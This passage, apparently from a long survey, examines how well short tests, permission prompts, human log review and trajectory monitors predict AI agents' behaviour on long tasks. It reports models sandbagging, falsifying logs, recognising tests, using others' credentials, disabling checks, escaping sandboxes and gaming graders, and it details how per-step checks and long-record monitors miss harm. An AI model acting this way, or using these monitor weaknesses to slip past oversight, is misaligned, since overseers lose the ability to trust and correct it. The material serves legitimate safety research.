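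During o3's training, the model did more "metagaming", which is reasoning about how a task is graded or watched when the task doesn't mention this. At the start of the training period that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, o3's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 2% of its runs on such tests. By the end, it did so in 20.6% of runs, although the training included no alignment tasks. On some tests, metagaming rose while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that guessing how a task is scored helps a model score well on almost any task.

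OpenAI gave o3 alignment training before releasing it, and the results varied by test. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in a test that pushes the agent hard towards a goal and then has it record values over a permitted limit, to see if it will falsify the log. They rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in another test, where the agent learns that a high score on a quiz will lead its developers to remove some of its abilities and not deploy it. The misaligned action in that test is mostly underperforming on purpose. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe such increases as rare. They can't yet tell whether the released model stopped falsifying logs for good reasons or only stopped writing down its suspicions.

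These situations are contrived, and none of them directly measures transfer to long tasks. But the same training made the same model much better on one test and worse on another, so it is risky to assume that a model that behaves well on a quiz will also behave well on a week-long task.

### Narrow roles in a team

Developers often split a large job among several agents, each with its own role. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone still does so in such a team. The study gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model.

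In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client with a goal such as raising a regional bank's profits or downsizing a company. The researchers based each of these tasks on a large enforcement action by a US federal agency, so a real company had already been accused of solving the client's problem unlawfully. They ran each task 15 times, and an AI judge scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models.

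The other two tasks involved writing software, with 50 runs each. One was a news recommender that had to maximise views, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The other was a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers scored both tasks by running the finished code.

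With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. On the consultancy's seven-point ethics scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Some of that gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals earn a perfect ethics score, but a gap of 2.27 points remained when the researchers counted only real proposals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave single agents an average of 0.72 out of 1 and teams 0.38.

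The transcripts suggest that this came from how the teams divided the work. A manager agent split the job into parts, and any constraint it didn't include in the instructions for a part tended to be lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those that only made financial projections or searched the web did their part without considering ethics. Single agents, which had the whole problem in front of them, always reasoned about ethics explicitly. When an agent in the consultancy did object, other agents ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

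Review by other agents didn't help much. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm of its own, but approved the proposal without mentioning the difference.

A team of agents could reproduce the overnight case without any of them disregarding an instruction. Suppose the programmer tells the manager to stay out of the customer database, and the manager tells a coding agent to "obtain realistic data for the last test" but doesn't pass on the ban. The coding agent copies the records and reports success. If it had been tested alone with the full instructions, it would have obeyed them.

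The effect depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with the newer Opus 4.5:

| Task | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 (0–1 scale) | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, the single agents and the teams improved by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. The researchers found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, but neither is a clean comparison, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini struggled to send the team's emails in the right format.

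All of these models are now old, and the study compares teams with single agents rather than long tasks with short ones. It still loosely supports the premise, because a developer who had tested Opus 4.1 only on its own would have wrongly predicted how it behaves in the teams of agents that companies use for bigger jobs. The Opus 4.5 figures suggest that better training can sometimes fix this, but a developer would have to test the team to know whether it had.

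### How much a short test can expose

Fixed tests before release have a simple statistical problem. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of overstepping its permissions at each step, and suppose the chance is the same at every step and independent of what happened before. The probability that it oversteps at least once in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of overstepping at each step, it has a 4.9% chance of overstepping at least once in a 50-step test and a 63% chance in a 1,000-step task. A developer who ran the short test a few times would probably see nothing wrong, and would then release an agent that oversteps in most of its long runs.

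More testing fixes this version of the problem. Over sixty runs of the 50-step test, the agent takes 3,000 steps and has a 95% chance of overstepping at least once. With several hundred runs, the developer could estimate the rate per step and calculate the risk for a task of any length. So if exposure were the only difficulty, short tests would predict behaviour on long tasks quite well, as long as the developer accounted for the greater number of steps.

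The estimate for the long task depends heavily on the assumption of independence, though. Suppose instead that 4.9% of tasks, whatever their length, contain a temptation the agent always gives in to, and the rest contain none. The short test and the long task would then both show overreach in 4.9% of runs. Or suppose the chance per step doubles to 0.2% after step 50, perhaps because the agent is running out of honest options. The short test would still show 4.9%, but the long task would show overreach in 86% of runs. A developer who has only the 50-step results cannot tell these cases apart.

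### Behaviour that needs a long run

Repeating a short test won't reveal a behaviour that can't happen in it. An agent can persist after a refusal only if the test continues after the refusal. A test that stops at the refusal would record that the system blocked the agent, which looks like success. Similarly, an agent may forget a rule it read 400 steps ago but is unlikely to forget one it read 20 steps ago. OpenAI's tests missed failures in a long-running model, and the company has since made longer interactions a focus of its testing.

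A run doesn't have to be very long for this to matter. Sheahan found failures in ChatGPT conversations by having AI models examine them. In one conversation, the assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background, gave delivery times, and later admitted that it couldn't do the work. In another, the assistant ended nearly every message with the same offer of further help, eight turns in a row. Any one of those offers would pass a test of a single reply.

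Once someone has noticed such a pattern, developers can often build a short test for it. To test for persistence, they can refuse an agent access to something and leave another way in, which might take ten steps. Testing for forgetting takes more work because the agent first needs a long history, but developers can supply one from an earlier run. They can't write a test for a pattern nobody has thought of. In a revision to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI conceded that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

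### When an agent recognises the test

All this assumes that the agent treats a test like real work. A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it is being tested, which can change how it acts. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* distinguishes this from ordinary mismatch, in which a model believes the test is real work but acts differently in deployment because the test was a poor copy of it. Making the test harder to recognise would fix only the problem of evaluation awareness.

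Developers have already lost some evidence because of this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator didn't trust its own results.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied behaved worse in a safety test than in comparable real situations. They compared the decisions an OpenAI agent makes when it comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. The usual worry is the reverse, that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, so tests make it look safer than it is.

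Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a comparison between a test of whether agents respect warnings and real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Success was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models' reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

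Knowing they are being evaluated doesn't seem to explain the gap by itself. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents only that they were being evaluated, success didn't change significantly. When they also named an objective, success rose substantially for the right objective and fell substantially for a wrong one. Success followed the same pattern when the agents guessed the objective themselves. According to Infobae, agents succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they guessed it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. This makes sense, because an agent on guard against planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning it finds in a file.

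In December 2026, OpenAI described the result as somewhat surprising but argued that the test was still useful, because models that scored better on it also tended to do better in production. That can help a developer choose between two models, but not predict how often the chosen one will ignore a warning. Two models that each passed half of the test could differ by up to 27 points in real use if their gaps lay at opposite ends of the range. Hsu and Arnesen also matched the test cases to the real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

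*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* gives some independent support for the idea that a model's guess about what a test measures matters more than its awareness of being tested. On a set of requests called FORTRESS, the open model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries.

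Awareness of being tested is hard to measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures on open models and found that they were barely correlated, so a model that scores high on one may score low on another. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that in its environments, models very rarely mentioned being tested, but it treats this rate as a lower bound on awareness, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

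Newer models seem to be getting better at this. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the main alignment findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that unchanged scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be right, but Hsu and Arnesen's study shows that evaluation awareness can also lower scores. Without knowing which way the increased awareness biased these scores, we can't infer much from their staying about the same.

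*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys the remedies. Developers can make test environments more like deployment, keep information about tests out of training, or try to suppress awareness of testing inside the model. OpenAI relies mainly on making tests realistic and admits that it has to keep making them more so, since stronger models are better at spotting synthetic data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that look deliberately placed.

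Longer tests are harder to keep realistic. If one in a hundred simulated tool responses contains a sign that it is simulated, an agent that makes 200 calls has an 87% chance of seeing at least one such sign. A developer who lengthens a test to deal with exposure may therefore also make it easier for the agent to recognise as a test.

### Continuing real conversations

To make their test realistic, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used conversations that ChatGPT users had held with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the share in real traffic, then checked the forecast after release.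 They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

The method fooled the models, or at least gave them few signs that they were being tested. When asked directly whether each conversation was a test, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in every set of ordinary tests as tests.

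The simulation's forecasts were good at predicting large changes in the rate of misbehaviour. For some kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers could also forecast from an existing set of deliberately difficult prompts. Across several releases, both methods covered 13 cases in which the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

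The simulation was worse at predicting exact rates. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that it would do better than simply assuming each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The results didn't support this hypothesis. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

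Chat is also the easy case, because most of what matters is in the conversation. A coding agent's next step depends on files, servers and earlier commands, and a single run can include hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased agent loose on the live systems would risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict. So the researchers had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent ran a command, this simulator made up the response, drawing on:

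- the record of the original run
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 runs by its own employees. A separate judge model then had to tell the real continuation from a simulated one. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal that the run is a test, and that developers must keep checking the results against live deployment.

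Simulations are useful for long tasks because they can start late in a run. A developer could give a new model the first 411 steps of a real overnight run and see what it does at step 412. The model would then have a long history, parts of which it might forget, and a failing test that came from real work. But the older model wrote those 411 steps, so the simulation won't show whether the new model would have taken a different route and got into trouble at step 200.

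The method also can't reliably find very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. If the cases are independent, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. They suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. That wouldn't help with dangers that come only from a new model's new abilities, because the old conversations contain few situations where those dangers could arise.

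Outside auditors can use a less accurate version of this method that relies on public data. Estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. The researchers tested this only on chat, so it is unclear whether public records would work for agents.

### Auditors that search for failures

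Adversarial auditing looks for rare failures by creating situations that can cause them, rather than waiting for those situations to arise. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power and has them try to make another model misbehave. An auditor changes the task or the environment, watches what the model does, and uses that to plan its next attempt. For instance, if the model leaves a locked file alone, the auditor might add a deadline or leave a password where the model can find it.

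OpenAI reports that these audits caught models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, as the overnight agent did. They also caught models removing validation checks that blocked their progress, trying to escape a restricted environment to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and builds a new test from it. The company can also check whether its safeguards would have detected and contained the failure.

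Auditing can show that a model is capable of some misbehaviour, but not how often it will happen. Auditors choose situations that are likely to go wrong, so a failure in one audit run out of ten doesn't imply a failure in one real task out of ten. OpenAI's account lists the kinds of failure but not how many attempts each one took, although the company plans to publish more. Auditors' environments can also look artificial. A model that finds a password conveniently close to a locked file may guess that it is in a test, and its guess about what the test measures could make misbehaviour more or less likely.

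An audit that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because the model may be safe, the auditor may not have thought of the right situation, or the model may have recognised the audit. OpenAI uses auditing as evidence alongside fixed tests and observation of real use, and wants to make it a core part of its case that a model is safe to release. For that, it would need to know how often its auditors find existing flaws. One way to measure this is to have them audit models in which other researchers have planted flaws.

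## Approving single actions and reading records by hand

The most common safeguard while an agent is working is a check on single actions, a rule applied to one proposed step at a time that returns "allow", "block" or "ask". If it returns "ask", a person gets a permission prompt and approves or rejects the step. The programmer in the overnight case might allow the agent to read project files, block it from the customer database, and have it ask before installing software.

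### Harm spread over several steps

Suppose a company's server backs up its database every night and runs a clean-up job that deletes copies older than 30 days. A fault has made every copy from the past eight nights unreadable, but nobody has noticed. An engineer asks an agent to free some disk space. Using only actions it has permission to take, the agent lists the old backups, shortens the retention period to seven days and runs the clean-up job, which deletes every readable copy.

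| Step | Why a check on this step allows it | What a checker would need to know to object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List the old backups | Reading changes nothing | There is nothing to object to yet |
| Shorten the retention period | The agent may change storage settings, and can change them back | The clean-up obeys this setting, and no copy from the past seven days is readable |
| Run the clean-up | The job runs routinely anyway | None of the copies it would spare is readable |

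A checker could first object when the agent shortens the retention period, but only by predicting what the clean-up job would do later. The change is harmless until the job runs, so a checker cautious enough to block it will probably block a lot of ordinary housekeeping too. The checker would have better evidence if it waited for the agent to give the clean-up command. But if the job also runs automatically at midnight, the agent never has to give that command, and the checker's last chance to object is when the agent changes the retention period.

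A checker with no memory could prevent this loss by enforcing a rule against deleting the last readable backup, as long as it tests the backups instead of just reading the command. The example is therefore much stronger evidence against checking only the command than against also checking the state of the system.

Other harms are hard to recognise without knowing the agent's earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and some steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. To catch the violation, a checker needs the user's original restriction and a record of what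 went into the file. Instructions planted in a vendor's note cause the copying, so this is misuse rather than misalignment, but a check on single actions would miss the same steps whatever caused them.

Even a checker that remembers the whole run can miss some violations. Take a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but may not let its offers depend on why she is busy. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers ten o'clock. In another, the free slots are the same but the busy one is a confidential interview, and it offers eleven. Neither offer is wrong by itself. The rule is about pairs of runs, $t$ and $t'$:

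$$q(t)=q(t')\ \text{ and }\ D(t)=D(t')\quad\Rightarrow\quad o(t)=o(t')$$

Here $q$ is the request, $D$ is what the assistant may use (the free and busy times), and $o$ is what it offers. A single run can't break this rule, because a run always matches itself. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch none of these violations.

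Nine language models also judged such runs step by step, in 30 trials each. Eight never objected, and the ninth objected in 3 trials, not much more often than it did to harmless runs. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the violation every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials. In the loan experiment described earlier, researchers caught a hidden signal similarly, by changing the applicant's nationality and checking whether the decision changed. But two runs can also differ by harmless chance, so checking a real agent would take many comparisons. The problem may not be common, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 attempts to provoke one.

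### Tighter permissions and rules that remember

One response is to tighten the agent's permissions. If the agent can't change the retention period, the backups survive, but the engineer has to do that part of the job herself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar trade-off for users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. They can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but they have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

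Users often give agents broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that an agent can gradually gain access to more tools without anyone reassessing whether its original task needs them.

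The other reply is to write rules that take earlier steps into account. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a language for such rules, describes an agent that must list the past week's transactions before it sends any money. It may then pay only people listed as senders, and only amounts that appear in the list. For the backups, a rule could require the engineer to approve any clean-up that follows a change to the retention period.

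In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the rule has to follow the data. Their monitor gives every new file the origins of everything the agent read to make it:

$$L(z')\supseteq L(z_1)\cup\dots\cup L(z_k)$$

$L$ is the set of origins, $z'$ is the new file and $z_1,\dots,z_k$ are the inputs. Renaming report.csv doesn't remove the invoice rows from its origins. But a file containing only the permitted totals also has those rows among its origins, so the monitor has to check how the agent made the file as well as which inputs it used.

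Hossain and colleagues tested this on two small open models, using tasks where planted instructions pushed the agent towards a violation. When the monitor could block actions, runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also finished four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. When they removed the monitor's memory of earlier steps, it caught 16 of 80 violations that depended on the history, compared with 69 when it had its memory. This is the most direct evidence for the premise about single actions.

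Pandey and colleagues found something similar when an agent could share calendar details only up to a total limit. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the user's purpose. A guard that added up everything the agent had shared reduced this to zero and blocked none of the harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard. In both studies, the researchers knew which violations to expect and could write rules for them, so the guards would probably do worse on unexpected violations.

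Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions also need complete records. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the record, their monitor's recall on history-dependent violations fell from 86% to 64%. The monitor blocked whatever it couldn't evaluate, so the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 83% to 77%. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that public collections of agent runs mostly leave out approvals, timestamps and changes of state. On those records, general rules about history gave the same results as a list of risky keywords would have.

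When several agents share a job, the record also has to cover all of them, because one may copy the data and another may send it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system that tracks such dependencies across agents. Some requirements may be impossible to write as rules. *Sapien* gives the example of whether an email faithfully summarises a document, and states that in general no policy can allow only appropriate runs.

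### What people do with permission prompts

When a rule's outcome is "ask", the check depends on the judgment of the person who replies. The Indian Express reports that METR listed several ways a monitor of single actions can fail, including a human reviewer wrongly clearing an action the monitor had flagged.

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts in its earlier account and 97% in August 2026. These rates don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back when a decision seems worth thinking about, or at least when they have an opinion about how the work should be done.

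Anthropic had an outside vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers to measure how often people catch dangerous requests. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that answering prompts wears people down.

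The 13.6% figure warrants caution. The testers had none of their own files to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the figure to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands.

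Hossain and colleagues provide a comparison from outside the company. They had 80 unpaid volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
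| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Even with the short description, these volunteers rejected 45% of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did, although many of the violations were harder to see. One likely reason is that half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, which gave them reason to stay alert. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use, so the testers' lower rate may be closer to what users would achieve.

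More information helped, but reviewing it took time. At 38.6 seconds per step, the overnight programmer would need about six and a half hours to review her agent's 600 steps. Linking the steps together may save some of that time and prevent more mistakes, but the study was too small to establish this. After adjustment, the linked display's effect ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than with the plain log to 4 points more. With each display, reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

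People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

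That may be right, but users interrupted mostly to get the work done. In 32% of cases they supplied missing context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the common reasons explicitly concerns permissions, although "corrections" might include a few such cases. Interrupting also works only if the user is watching, which the overnight programmer can't do while asleep. The figures come from one company's product, and Claude did the classification. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

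People were also less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users.

### How well people read the record

Reading the record afterwards avoids the constant interruptions and can reveal things that checking only the result would miss. In a study published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh observed a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists turn ordinary research tasks into repeatable tests for agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Lab members examine the results and records afterwards instead of watching the agents work.

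One task asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly with a lot of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. This is a small example of a reward for results failing where human review succeeded, although the reviewers were specialists whose job was to study the agent's runs.

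In another task, agents labelled when a fly's leg was on the ground, and an error in those labels could be hard to notice. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. The lead researcher could quickly check for bigger problems by seeing whether a walking fly's left and right legs alternated, but a one-frame shift barely disturbs that pattern. Such a shift would be a mistake rather than misalignment, but someone reading the records for misalignment has to find things just as small.

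Passi and Singh also describe a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart. To answer this one question, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. In the agents they studied, companies had put more effort into pause buttons and approval prompts than into the knowledge and visibility a user needs to use them well. They recommend that builders:

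- let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it
- provide clearer controls for setting limits in advance
- show the information that matters for the task and the user, and not everything at once

Organisations that use agents should make sure they can get the logs of any incident, and should give overseers the time, expertise and authority to stop a run. They should also have teams and the wider organisation review the work, so that oversight doesn't depend on one user. These recommendations rest on close observation, but Passi and Singh didn't measure whether following them catches more failures.

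A small test of a better display had discouraging results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. In their first experiment, one participant believed the agent's log when it listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tried it found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

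People who supervise coding agents can be overconfident about the agents' code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, but participants found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

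Skill in the programming language helped, with success rising from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users develop better instincts for when to step in. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. This fits the advice to give overseers more time and expertise, but participants must have spent some of the extra time fixing the fault after finding it.

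These experiments are small and artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most empirical research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks and has lost touch with how people oversee AI in practice. Planted faults are also not misalignment, although detecting either requires noticing a problem in something that passes its checks.

SHADE-Arena, a 2025 set of tests in which agents had secret harmful tasks, allows a direct comparison, and Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* reports that human readers reached an AUC of 0.65 after an average of 103 minutes with a transcript, while the best AI monitor reached 0.87. AUC stands for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold for raising an alarm changes. It equals the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen harmful run a higher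 suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC}=P(S_{\text{harmful}}>S_{\text{harmless}})+\tfrac12\,P(S_{\text{harmful}}=S_{\text{harmless}})$$

Given one harmful run and one harmless run, the human readers would have ranked them correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

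## Automated monitors that judge a whole trajectory

The AI monitor that outperformed human readers on SHADE-Arena read fairly short records. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues' *Paranoid Monitors* (2026) puts a typical run there at 20,000 to 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Real records can be much longer. Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, where the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 having AI models read them, and its investigators still doubted how far they could trust the models.

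Trajectory-level monitoring judges a sequence of steps together, so it can catch harm that no single step reveals. However, it is hard to get a model to judge a very long sequence well.

### Three ways to read a long record

The simplest design gives a model the whole trajectory at once and asks for a suspicion score, say from 1 to 5. For the overnight run, that would be 600,000 tokens if each of the 600 steps takes up 1,000. Nothing is left out, so the model can consider the programmer's ban, the settings file and the stolen password together. However, models get worse at using what they read as the input grows, even when it fits within their limits.

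Yang and colleagues measured this with a SHADE-Arena task in which an agent works out from a user's emails what she owes her friends, then pays them. They planted violations in some runs and added irrelevant email and file searches until the longest records exceeded 50,000 tokens. In one violation, the agent paid an address with one letter wrong. In others, it paid the wrong person, split a banned payment into three smaller ones, or used money from a budget category the user had ruled out. The researchers then calculated a "suspicion gap":

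$$\Delta=\mu_{\text{malicious}}-\mu_{\text{benign}}$$

The gap is the average score of runs with a violation minus the average score of matching runs without one. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the whole record, the gap shrank to nearly zero in the longest runs. Beyond 30,000 tokens, such monitors could rate harmless runs as more suspicious than harmful ones. The decline was steepest for the misspelt address and the split payment, where the monitor has to connect pieces of evidence that lie far apart. The monitor did poorly on the other two violations at every length.

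The test may exaggerate the effect of length. For three of the four violations, irrelevant searches made up more than half of the longest records, which may partly explain the result. The monitor also had instructions to treat unauthorised actions as suspicious only if the agent shared sensitive information or used it for harm, which is poor guidance for spotting a forbidden budget category. Newer models may also handle long records better. But 50,000 tokens is only a twelfth of the length of the overnight run, so length may still be a problem for monitoring runs like that one.

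A designer can instead split the record into passages and have the monitor score each one separately. If each passage has 25 steps, the monitor reads 24 passages of 25,000 tokens, a length it can handle. But the overnight agent starts reasoning in passage 15 that it must pass the last test by any means, opens the settings file in passage 16 and uses the password in passage 17, so no passage shows all three steps. Copying the programmer's instructions into every passage would let the monitor see the ban on the database, and overlapping the passages would reunite steps that are close together. Neither change would help the monitor connect three small payments spread over a night.

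The monitor must also combine the 24 scores. Averaging would hide one bad passage, as it hid one bad step in the mathematics example. Taking the highest score avoids this and shows a reviewer which passage to read first, but a false alarm in any passage then flags the whole run.

In the third design, a model summarises each passage, and another model judges the summaries together. Very long records may need summaries of summaries. The judge gets an overview of the whole night in a few thousand tokens, but it can't see anything the summaries left out. "Read configuration files and looked for realistic test data" would be a fair summary of passage 16, but it omits the password, whose importance only becomes clear in passage 17.

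Yang and colleagues tested a simple, related design they call a ledger. One model reads the entire record and lists the relevant facts in neutral terms, and a second model scores the run from that list alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this brought the suspicion gap above 1.5 for most violations in the longest runs. For the forbidden budget category, it helped all seven Claude models they tested. The ledger also prevented refusals. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the split payments directly, it refused in at least 80% of cases at every length, apparently because it treated the question as a request to help with money laundering.

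The neutral wording sometimes gave the judge too little reason to suspect a violation, as with a plain list of three modest payments. The comparison also favours the ledger, because the researchers wrote a different extraction prompt for each violation but gave the model reading the whole record one general prompt. The extraction prompts specified what kind of fact to look for, and a monitor of real traffic usually won't have that guidance.

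### A running estimate of risk

A monitor that judges a run only after it ends can't stop it. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that updates its estimate after every step. A small language model, the observer, reads the agent's record. The monitor uses the observer's hidden representations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text, rather than a verdict from the observer. The monitor therefore needs no access to the agent's own internals.

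TRACES first learns a small bank of patterns that recur across many agents' steps. It compresses the observer's representation of step $t$ into a short code $z_t$ and compares that code with each pattern $k$:
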